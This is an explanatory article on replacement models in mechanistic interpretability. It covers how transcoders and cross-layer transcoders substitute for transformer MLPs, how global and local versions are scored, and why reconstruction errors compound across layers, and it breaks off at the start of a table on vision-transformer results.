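# Local and Global Replacement Models for Tracing Computation in Neural Networks

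## Replacing parts of a network with parts that can be read

A replacement model is a version of a trained neural network in which researchers have swapped some hard-to-read parts for substitutes that are easier to interpret. They study how the substitutes interact to try to learn how the original network arrives at its output. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which explains the behaviour of neural networks through their internal computations. Researchers have so far applied it mainly to language models, which take a text and predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers choose how such a model learns but do not write the steps it ends up using, so researchers have to recover those steps afterwards.

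There are two kinds of replacement model. The global replacement model runs by itself on any text, but its results drift from those of the original model. The local replacement model reproduces the original exactly, but only on the prompt researchers built it for. Both use the same trained substitutes for one component of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

### Inside a transformer

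A transformer first converts each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two components: attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Neither component overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it. The running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

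$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream that enters the layer, $h'_\ell$ the stream after attention and $h_\ell$ the stream that leaves. Since every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the embeddings plus all the attention and MLP outputs up to that point. After the last layer the model turns the final vector into one score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the logits fix the probabilities for the next token.

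Attention moves information between token positions. A layer runs several attention heads in parallel, and each head has two parts. The first determines where to read from by scoring how well each earlier position matches the current one and turning the scores into weights, called the attention pattern. The second determines what to move. It applies a fixed matrix to the residual stream at the earlier positions and adds up the results using the weights.

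An example from GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied OpenAI model, shows both where an attention head attends and what it carries forward. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave the model a sentence in which "WebM" occurs twice. At the second "Web", one head attends to the earlier "M" because that "M" came right after a "Web". The head then carries forward the identity of the token "M", which raises the model's score for "M" as the next token.

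The MLP processes each position separately. It computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant vectors, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The entries of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ are the MLP's neurons, usually many more than the residual stream has dimensions. One further operation, normalization, rescales the stream before a component reads it, dividing by a number that depends on the stream itself. Nonlinearity therefore enters in three places: the MLP neurons, the attention pattern and the normalization denominators.

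### Why single neurons are often hard to interpret

Reading an MLP neuron by neuron is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to people. The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space can't have more mutually perpendicular directions than dimensions, so some features' directions overlap, and a readout of one picks up traces of others. This causes little error when features are rarely active together. In the smallest case, which Shi and colleagues describe, two features are stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder still misses half the variance of each.

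Researchers disagree about how much this hampers work with neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia-70M, a small open model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They looked for circuits, subsets of the model's parts that carry out a behaviour. Fewer than 100 learned features and associated error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. This comparison somewhat favours the features, because each error term is a whole vector and a neuron is a single number. Crowdworkers also rated the features easier to interpret than neurons.

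Two years later, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reran the agreement test on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They counted neurons inside the MLP instead of the coordinates of its output, which earlier comparisons had used. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for scoring importance as well, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost completely. The neurons in these small circuits may still be hard to describe, so the case for learned features now depends more on legibility than on circuit size.

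### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that re-expresses one of the model's internal vectors as a sum of a few items from a very long list. The items are its features, and researchers usually label each by looking at the texts on which it is most active. A transcoder has almost the same form. Both take an input vector $x$ and compute

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat y = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec},$$

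and training minimizes

$$\|y - \hat y\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

Here $z$ holds the feature activations. Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ determines when one feature becomes active, and each column of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the output. The vectors $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are constants. The first term of the loss penalizes the difference between the reconstruction $\hat y$ and the target $y$. The second term, the sum of the activations, pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. For an SAE, the target is the input itself, $y = x$. For a transcoder, $x$ is the input to an MLP and $y$ is the MLP's output.

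This change matters for circuits because an SAE describes a vector without replacing the MLP, so an SAE feature before the MLP can influence one after it only through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one text may show that this feature helps activate a feature after the MLP, but not whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature could be active on other texts without this effect.

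A transcoder models the computation itself, so its features bridge the MLP. The contribution of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$ to feature $j$ at a later layer $\ell'$, at the same token position, is

$$z_i^{\ell}\,\bigl(d_i^{\ell} \cdot e_j^{\ell'}\bigr),$$

where $z_i^{\ell}$ is the earlier feature's activation, $d_i^{\ell}$ its decoder vector and $e_j^{\ell'}$ the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the text. Suppose the dot product in brackets is 0.5. An activation of 4 then adds 2 to the later feature's input, and an activation of 6 on some other text adds 3.

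The formula covers the direct path through the residual stream. Paths through attention heads are also linear when the attention pattern is held fixed, because each head then moves information with a fixed matrix. Normalization is linear too when its denominator is held constant, because it then only multiplies by a fixed number. The later feature's activation is not linear, because the feature activates only if the summed contributions exceed its threshold.

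Like an MLP, a transcoder contains a nonlinear function, but Ge and colleagues argue that the sparsity of its hidden units makes it easier to interpret. The units on either side of a transcoder's nonlinearity are the interpretable features themselves, whereas in an MLP they are neurons that need not correspond to any feature.

Because the bracketed factor depends only on trained weights, it can also show what a feature responds to without running any text through the model. For one GPT-2 Small feature, Dunefsky and colleagues compared the encoder vector with every token embedding and found "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski" among the best matches, all surname endings. Transcoder features also seem no less interpretable than SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, the same researchers judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE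 features interpretable. The sample is small, and the judges had invented the method themselves.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder serves a single MLP. When a concept stays relevant over many layers, each layer's transcoder may need its own copy of the feature, and the circuit fills up with chains of near-duplicates. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) removes the need for copies: a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it for a network of $L$ layers as

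$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\bigr), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

The vector $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is that layer's encoder matrix, and $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of the features that read from $x^{\ell}$. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The matrix $W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}$ holds the decoder vectors that layer $\ell'$ features use to write to layer $\ell$. The reconstruction $\hat y^{\ell}$ of the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$ is a sum over the features of layer $\ell$ and every earlier layer.

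Training adjusts all layers together to minimize the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2, \qquad L_{\mathrm{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\bigl(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\bigr).$$

$N$ is the number of features per layer, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. The researchers choose the constants $\lambda$ and $c$. Because tanh rises and then levels off near 1, a strongly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty however strong it gets, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. The tanh includes the decoder length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

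A CLT is much larger than a set of per-layer transcoders, with 465 decoder matrices instead of 30 for a 30-layer network. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, would take roughly 3,800 hours to train on an H100 graphics processor. They argue that the simpler circuits justify the extra compute, but add that per-layer transcoders also give useful results. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used per-layer transcoders to study open Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

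### The two versions

Researchers build the global replacement model by replacing every MLP's output with its transcoder's reconstruction and leaving attention unchanged. The result is a complete network that can run on any text. Later transcoders read a residual stream that includes the outputs of earlier ones, so it differs slightly from the stream they were trained on, and nothing corrects these differences.

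A local replacement model is built from the original network's run on one prompt. Researchers add stored error terms to the reconstructions and freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values from that run, so that every activation and logit matches the original. Because the error terms and frozen values are specific to that prompt, a different prompt requires a new local model.

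A global replacement model can run on any prompt but only approximates the original network, while a local replacement model matches the network exactly for a single prompt.

### History

The elements of the method came together in the year before March 2025. Marks and colleagues had SAEs for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but the reconstructions left 1–15% of the variance unexplained. They kept this remainder as a node in the circuit beside the features, which introduced error nodes to the field. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses them in its SAE experiments, holding the error measured on the original input fixed so that the network gives the same outputs with the SAEs inserted as without them.

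Two groups, Ge and colleagues and Dunefsky and colleagues, introduced transcoders in 2024. Both traced feature contributions on single prompts with the attention pattern held fixed, and both separated out the part of each connection that stays the same across inputs. Ge and colleagues labelled SAE errors "uninterpretable leaf nodes" and removed them before isolating a circuit. In their title, "local" refers to circuits that explain an intermediate feature and "global" to circuits that explain the network's final output, which differs from how the words are used for replacement models.

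In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic combined these methods on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced all the MLPs with a CLT, restored the error nodes and described both versions, the "replacement model" and the "local replacement model". They credit Elhage and colleagues (2021) with separating attention into a pattern and a linear transfer, which the local version depends on.

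### The work a replacement model involves

Researchers first run the global replacement model and measure how closely its outputs match the original network's. They then work out why errors that look modest in any single layer grow once every layer has been replaced. Correcting the errors on a chosen prompt gives the local replacement model, which researchers use to build an attribution graph of the linear contributions among tokens, features, error nodes and outputs. They check how much of the graph runs through error nodes. Because the local model can match the original's values without computing them by the same steps, they also change a feature in the original network and see whether the effects predicted by the graph follow. The remaining task is to generalize from what the network did on one prompt to what it does on all prompts.

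## Running the global replacement model and scoring it

Researchers run a global replacement model just as they would run the original network, with the transcoders standing in for the MLPs. With a tilde marking values from the replacement's own run, layer $\ell$ of a network with a CLT computes

$$\tilde h'_\ell = \tilde h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\tilde h_{\ell-1}), \qquad \tilde a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\tilde h'_\ell\bigr), \qquad \tilde h_\ell = \tilde h'_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\tilde a^{\ell'} .$$

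With per-layer transcoders, the sum reduces to the term $\ell'=\ell$. The global replacement model has no frozen values or error terms. Each attention head computes its pattern from this model's residual stream, so it may attend to a different token than it did in the original model.

At the first replaced layer, the stream $\tilde h'_\ell$ is identical to the original model's. Above that layer, the encoders receive inputs unlike those in their training data, which Ameisen and colleagues call "off-distribution". A transcoder there can make errors both because it copies its MLP imperfectly even on familiar inputs and because training never penalized its mistakes on unfamiliar ones. Each layer's error changes the inputs to later layers, so the gap from the original model tends to widen with depth.

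### How often the replacement predicts the same token

Ameisen and colleagues ran this procedure on their 18-layer research model. Its first layer has no MLP, so the CLT covers the other 17. They trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features in total and measured how often the replacement model and the original had the same top next token. This rate rose with CLT size and reached 50% for the largest.

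A set of per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features matched the original model less often than the CLT did. This comparison somewhat favours the CLT, because it takes more compute to train. With equal training compute, the CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the CLT with the model's own neurons, setting every neuron below a certain activation to zero. The results depend heavily on the threshold, since a low enough one keeps every neuron and reproduces the original network. They varied the threshold and marked the point where an automated evaluation rated the remaining neuron activations about as interpretable as transcoder features. Both kinds of transcoder clearly beat the thresholded neurons on reconstruction error, sparsity and interpretability.

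The 50% figure depends heavily on the choice of test tokens. Ameisen and colleagues took short passages from the Pile, a public collection of texts, excluding its books. To filter out what they call "boring" tokens, they kept only next tokens that the original model predicts correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The remaining tokens include "coupled" after "the optical fiber 104 is optically" in a patent, and "luck" after "Good" in a line of dialogue.

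Because of the first condition, the original model scores 100% on this test set, so any prediction that matches the original's is also correct. The replacement model matches the original on half of the test set, which is far better than chance because there are thousands of possible tokens.

The confidence limit makes the test harder. A moderate disturbance will usually leave the top token unchanged if the original gives it 95% probability, but a slight one can change it if the original gives it 40% and a rival 38%. On ordinary text, which includes tokens the original predicts with high confidence, agreement would probably exceed 50%, by an amount that depends on the text. The 50% figure is therefore most useful for comparing replacement models on the same test set, and isn't comparable to a match rate from unfiltered text.

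### Reconstruction error and the number of active features

The same CLT looks much better when researchers compare its output with the original's at each layer separately. For this test they feed every encoder the original network's residual stream and compare the reconstruction $\hat y$ with the true MLP output $y$. They usually normalize the squared error, for example as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

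$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\hat y\|^2}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(y_j)} .$$

An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction. A substitute that always produced the average output would score 1, and scores above 1 are possible.

Ameisen and colleagues report that the 10-million-feature CLT had a normalized error of about 11.5%, averaged across layers, and an average of 88 active features per token. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, an error of 21.7%, and 235 active features per token.

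The error is hard to interpret without the number of active features, because a dictionary can usually reduce its error by using more features at once, which makes the result harder to read. The Haiku CLT had higher error and more active features than the CLT for the research model, even though it had three times as many features in total and was trained on about five times as many tokens. The larger model seems harder to replace.

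Within each model, larger CLTs did better. For the 18-layer model, the researchers kept the sparsity penalty constant, and the error fell while the number of active features stayed roughly the same. For Haiku, they had to raise the penalty as the CLT grew to keep the number of active features from growing too. With the higher penalty, both the error and the number of active features fell. They based the target of a few hundred active features or fewer on early trials of what produced interpretable graphs.

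The same CLT has an average reconstruction error of 11.5% and a token match of 50%. Each layer receives a clean input in the reconstruction test, but in the running replacement model it receives what the layers below have produced.

### Choosing a score for the output

Token match is easy to understand but crude, because it ignores every probability except the highest. KL divergence compares the full distributions. If the original gives token $t$ probability $p(t)$ and the replacement gives it $q(t)$, then

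$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Researchers average it over many tokens.

A replacement model can miss the original model's top token and still have a low KL divergence, or match that token and have a much higher one. Suppose the original gives its top two tokens probabilities of 40% and 38%, and the replacement swaps those two values and leaves the rest unchanged. The top tokens no longer match, but the KL divergence is only about 0.001. Now suppose the original gives one token 75% and the replacement gives it 30%, with the remaining probability spread in the same proportions as before. If that token still ranks first, the top tokens match, but the KL divergence is about 0.43.

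Researchers can also measure how much worse the replacement predicts real text. A language model's cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log p(t^*)$, where $t^*$ is the token that comes next. The loss increase is the replacement's loss minus the original's, often given as a percentage. This score compares each model with the text, not with the other model, so differences can cancel if the replacement does worse than the original on some tokens and better on others. KL divergence is never negative, so its values on different tokens can't cancel.

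In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) patched sparse substitutes into several small models and measured the increase in loss on 500,000 tokens of web text. To score interpretability, they had a language model write an explanation of each feature and then tested how well the explanation identified the texts that activate it.

On Pythia-160M, with 32 features active at a time, SAEs raised the loss by 1.10% and transcoders by 1.23%. Loss alone would therefore have favored the SAEs, even though the transcoders' explanations were more accurate, at 78.7% against 70.2%. Loss differences this small may not be reliable, however. When Paulo and colleagues allowed 64 active features, the transcoders' loss increase rose to 1.46%, although extra features should make it easier to copy the MLP.

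The same study introduced skip transcoders, which add a linear map from the MLP's input to its output alongside the sparse features. They did better on both measures, with a loss increase of 0.73% and an explanation accuracy of 80.9%. But because part of the output bypasses the features, a better score doesn't necessarily mean that the features account for more of what the MLP does.

Reconstruction error measures differences in the vectors inside the network, while KL divergence and loss increase measure changes in its predictions. A large reconstruction error may not matter if later layers ignore the part that is wrong, while a small error in a direction that later layers depend on may change the prediction. KL divergence or loss increase therefore better shows whether the substitutes preserve the model's behaviour. Researchers who want to read intermediate steps from the replacement also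 need its internal vectors to be close to the original's.

### Neurons that win on one score and lose on another

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) shows that the choice of score can determine which substitute looks better. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether the model's own neurons could replace transcoder features in Google's Gemma 3 4B. Neurons in this model can have positive or negative activations, so they treated each neuron as two features, one for each sign. They kept only the strongest activations in a layer, about 50 of them, and set the rest to zero. They then used the MLP's original output weights to reconstruct its output from the remaining activations.

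Without further changes the neurons did badly, with a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1. This agrees with what Ameisen and colleagues had found for thresholded neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one extra matrix for the pruned output, so that the reconstruction became

$$\hat y = W_{\mathrm{recon}}\,y_{\mathrm{pruned}} .$$

With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, but their FVU remained much higher. Other additions, such as a linear connection from the layer's input, narrowed the FVU gap without improving the KL divergence. The researchers found the same pattern in other models. They concluded that some of the structure transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour.

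That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison was somewhat uneven. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the extra matrix on both FVU and KL divergence, so it could learn directly to preserve the model's predictions. Standard transcoder training minimizes only reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. Part of the neurons' advantage may therefore come from the training objective, and a fairer test would give the transcoders a similar correction. Still, the result weakens the earlier case against neurons, since adding one matrix reversed the ranking on KL divergence.

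Transcoders also capture some concepts that single neurons do not. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for features that detect particular two-word phrases, using 1,500 phrases from web text. Simple classifiers built on neurons scored an average of 0.988 out of 1. The researchers then checked the text on which each chosen unit was most active. The transcoder feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none, despite the neurons' high classifier scores.

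It is unclear, including to Shabalin and Piotrowski, whether Gemma itself uses such phrase features. If it does not, a transcoder could reduce its reconstruction error by learning them without becoming a better account of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski's main results are for per-layer transcoders on base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, so they may not apply to large CLTs.

The neurons also did worse on the replacement score, which measures how much of an attribution graph's influence comes through features rather than error nodes. The Gemma Scope transcoders, which Google released for its Gemma models, scored higher than the neurons at practical levels of sparsity, but another family of transcoders did not. Despite its name, the replacement score doesn't measure how well a global replacement model predicts text.

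### Scoring both versions of an image generator

Image generators need a different output score because they do not predict tokens. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied the method to FLUX.1 schnell, an open text-to-image diffusion model. The model starts from random noise and removes it in four steps, running the same transformer at each step.

The first 19 blocks of the network keep text and image in separate streams, each with its own MLP. Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders for both streams in 16 of these blocks, 32 in total. Each transcoder has 49,152 features and also receives the current denoising step as an input. The other three blocks, and 38 later blocks that process text and image together, kept their original MLPs, so even the full replacement leaves much of the network unchanged.

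On the original network's activations, the normalized error was 0.04 to 0.30 for the image transcoders and 0.001 to 0.011 for the text transcoders. The researchers then replaced all 32 MLPs at once in all four denoising steps, with no corrections, and generated images for 512 prompts. They compared the final latents, the compressed arrays that a decoder turns into pictures, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two latents point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

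Mazur and colleagues also scored a local replacement model, which they built for one denoising step at a time while the original network ran the other three.

| Version | Steps replaced | Mean cosine similarity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, no corrections | All four | 0.7839 | 0.4786 |
| Local | First only | 0.9854 | 0.025 |
| Local | Second only | 0.9982 | 0.0031 |
| Local | Third only | 0.9997 | 0.00054 |
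| Local | Fourth only | 1.0000 | 0.000079 |

In the ten examples that Mazur and colleagues show, the global model's images keep the composition, object placement and style, but differ in textures, small objects and sharp edges. They consider this close enough for circuit analysis, which seems reasonable for questions about where objects appear but less so for questions about fine detail. The cosine similarity of 0.78 is hard to judge alone because they do not score a cruder substitute, such as replacing each MLP with its average output, or compare the latents of unrelated images.

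The local model's scores are nearly perfect because the stored error terms restore each MLP's output. Even a transcoder with random weights would pass this test. The small remaining differences come from numerical rounding. Later denoising steps amplify these rounding errors, so the similarity is lowest when the replacement happens in the first step. The local scores confirm that the software works as intended, but only the global score tests the transcoders.

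### Matching outputs by different steps

A good global score means that the substitutes carry enough information to reproduce the network's outputs on texts like those in the test, though they may compute those outputs differently. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a CLT with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function from the original's, and could then make large errors on unusual inputs. They hope that training on varied data and requiring the CLT to match every layer's MLP output will reduce this risk.

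Shabalin and Piotrowski tested part of this concern by comparing the Jacobian of the MLP with that of the transcoder. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. For a transcoder in Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two matrices was only about 0.3.

Nearly all of this agreement came from features that closely match a single neuron. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. A transcoder can therefore approximate an MLP's output on a given input and still respond quite differently when that input changes. The test covers only very small changes, so it does not show how the two would compare after a large intervention.

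A bad score is also hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues call the global comparison a "hard" evaluation because one error anywhere can ruin the final prediction. When the replacement picks the wrong token, the cause might be a missing feature in an early layer, an attention head that attended to the wrong position, or many small errors that added up. Most of the features could still be right, including those a researcher wants to study. Researchers have to look at individual prompts and layers to find out which ones are.

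## Why errors grow when every layer is replaced at once

A CLT with a reconstruction error of only 11.5% matched the original model's top token half the time, partly because its encoders read a residual stream that substitutes at earlier layers had altered. The difference between the altered and original streams follows a recursion from layer to layer, and researchers can measure each term.

### How the gap passes from one layer to the next

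Suppose the original network and a global replacement model with per-layer transcoders process the same text. Let $h_\ell$ and $\tilde h_\ell$ be their respective residual streams after layer $\ell$, and let $d_\ell = \tilde h_\ell - h_\ell$. Let $T_\ell$ be the transcoder that replaces $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$. Both models start from the same embeddings, so $d_0 = 0$.

At each layer, both models add an attention output to the stream, and then an MLP or transcoder output. Subtracting the original's stream from the replacement's gives

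$$d_\ell = d_{\ell-1} + \bigl[\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\tilde h_{\ell-1}) - \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\bigr] + \bigl[T_\ell(\tilde h'_\ell) - \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\bigr].$$

The final bracket mixes two effects, because the transcoder copies its MLP imperfectly and also reads a different input. Adding and subtracting $T_\ell(h'_\ell)$, the transcoder's output on the original stream, separates them:

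$$d_\ell = d_{\ell-1} + \Delta A_\ell + \Delta T_\ell - e_\ell,$$

where

$$\Delta A_\ell = \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\tilde h_{\ell-1}) - \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \quad \Delta T_\ell = T_\ell(\tilde h'_\ell) - T_\ell(h'_\ell), \quad e_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell) - T_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The term $e_\ell$ is the layer's fresh error, the mistake the transcoder makes even when given the original network's input. Reconstruction error measures only this term. The other terms are inherited error, which would be zero if the stream entering the layer were correct. The gap $d_{\ell-1}$ carries over in full because layers only add to the residual stream, so a later layer can remove an error only by adding its negative.

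For small gaps, the changes in attention and transcoder output are roughly proportional to the gap, and the recursion becomes

$$d_\ell \approx M_\ell\, d_{\ell-1} - e_\ell, \qquad d_L \approx -\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} M_L M_{L-1}\cdots M_{\ell+1}\, e_\ell .$$

Here $d_\ell$ contains the gaps at all token positions, since attention can carry an error from one position to another. The matrix $M_\ell$ describes what layer $\ell$ does to an incoming gap. An error from layer 2 of a 17-layer model passes through 15 of these matrices before it reaches the output, while an error from layer 16 passes through one. The final gap therefore depends on the size of the errors each layer adds, whether they point in similar directions, and whether later layers stretch or shrink them.

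### What stretches an inherited error

Feature thresholds can turn a small difference in input into a large difference in output. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1 and receives an input of 0.98 in the original network, so it is inactive. If drift in the residual stream raises the input to 1.01, the activation jumps from 0 to 1.01, and the transcoder adds the feature's decoder vector scaled by 1.01. The activation of an ordinary ReLU feature with the same threshold would change by only 0.01. Transcoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features have a related problem, because when drift pushes one feature into the active set, it also pushes another out.

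Thresholds can also stop an error from spreading. If a feature's input stays below the threshold despite the error, its activation remains exactly zero. Normalization may shrink the error too, and later components may not respond to the direction in which it lies.

Attention patterns can also shift. Suppose a head's scores for two earlier tokens are 2.0 and 1.6, and no other token matters. The head gives them weights of about 60% and 40%. If drift swaps the scores, the weights swap too, and the head takes most of its information from the wrong token. Changing even one direction can have a large effect. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed one component from the weights that determine what a particular head in GPT-2 Small looks for. The head's attention moved sharply to the first token, and one attention weight changed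 by 0.775. They chose this component because it interacted strongly with others, so ordinary drift would usually have a smaller effect.

The remaining amplifier is the transcoder's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data. The original MLP would also respond to a disturbed stream, and a good copy would respond in the same way. Let $\tilde e_\ell$ be the transcoder's error on the drifted input, $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\tilde h'_\ell) - T_\ell(\tilde h'_\ell)$. Then

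$$\Delta T_\ell = \bigl[\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\tilde h'_\ell) - \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\bigr] + e_\ell - \tilde e_\ell .$$

Ordinary training keeps $e_\ell$ small but does not limit $\tilde e_\ell$, so the transcoder may respond to drift quite differently from the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, which suggests that this often happens.

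### An illustrative example with 17 layers

The layer count and error size in this example come from the 18-layer model, and the other numbers are invented to show the scale of these effects. Suppose each of 17 MLPs writes a vector of length 1 and all 17 vectors are perpendicular, so their sum has a squared length of 17. Each transcoder makes a new error with a squared length of 0.115. The relative squared error is the squared length of the final gap between the original and replacement sums, divided by 17, so a replacement that wrote nothing would score 1.

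| Assumption | Squared length of final gap | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors that merely add | 1.96 | 0.115 |
| Independent errors; each layer multiplies inherited error by 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.035 |
| Independent errors; each layer multiplies inherited error by 1.1 | 13.4 | 0.79 |
| Errors that merely add, with a cosine similarity of 0.1 between each pair | 5.1 | 0.30 |
| Errors that merely add and all point the same way | 33.2 | 1.96 |

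Independent errors have no preferred direction relative to one another, so their squared lengths add on average. The total error grows with depth, but the signal grows in proportion, so the relative error stays at 0.115. Adding layers is therefore not enough by itself to make the relative error grow.

With a factor of 1.1 per layer, the squared length of the inherited gap grows by 1.21 each time, and the total is

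$$0.115 \times \frac{1.21^{17}-1}{0.21} \approx 13.4 .$$

The relative error rises to about 0.79. The first five layers account for 64% of it because their errors are amplified the most, so an early layer can contribute far more to the total error than its own reconstruction error suggests.

When all the errors point the same way, their lengths add, rather than their squared lengths. The gap then has length $17\sqrt{0.115} \approx 5.76$, and the relative error is about 1.96, which is worse than writing nothing. Even a cosine similarity of 0.1 between each pair of errors raises the relative error from 0.115 to 0.30.

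The errors of real dictionaries may well have such a tendency. Shi and colleagues describe work by Engels and colleagues (2025) on SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, in which a linear function of the SAE's input predicted part of its error. The average $R^2$ across coordinates was between 0.15 and 0.72, where 1 would mean perfect prediction, so these errors are partly systematic. Neighbouring layers read similar residual streams, so their transcoders might make similar mistakes, although the SAE results are not a direct test of this.

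The example leaves out the embeddings and attention outputs, which are also part of the residual stream. The relative error also does not determine the token match rate, because the prediction depends on whether the error lies in directions that later layers use.

### One layer at a time and all layers together

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) compares the effects of replacing one MLP and replacing all four in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The researchers trained each per-layer transcoder to preserve the model's predictions while the other three layers kept their original MLPs. Replacing one MLP raised the cross-entropy loss by 0.13 to 0.19, depending on how many features were active. Replacing all four with the same transcoders raised it by 0.56 to 0.99.

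Replacing all four layers at once raised the loss somewhat more than four times the single-layer increase, which would be 0.52 to 0.76. This comparison is rough because loss increases need not add across layers and the ranges cover several transcoders. A four-layer model also has few layers over which errors can grow.

Most published scores for sparse dictionaries come from one layer at a time. The usual test inserts one dictionary into the running model and measures how much the loss rises. Every component before the dictionary is original, so its input is correct and $d_{\ell-1}=0$. Every layer after it is also original, so no other transcoder has to process its error. The test therefore measures the effect of one fresh error on the output, but not how the dictionaries respond to one another or whether their errors align. A suite with excellent single-layer scores could still fail when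 researchers use all its dictionaries at once.

### Which layers researchers can replace

Image classifiers provide the clearest evidence of how errors change with depth. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP models that are 12-layer vision transformers. These models divide an image into patches, give each patch a token, and add a class token whose final vector represents the whole image. They classify the image by comparing that vector with vectors for the class names.

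Chatzoudis and colleagues trained transcoders on the original model's activations, then replaced growing ranges of MLPs with them, always including the last layer's MLP. Each replaced layer received what the layers below it had produced. The table shows the percentage of images that ViT-B/32, the version with larger patches, classified correctly when transcoders replaced the MLPs for all tokens.

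| Layers replaced (numbered 0–11) | CIFAR-100, per-layer | CIFAR-100, CLT | ImageNet-100, per-layer | ImageNet-100, CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 61.65 | 80.42 | 80.42 |
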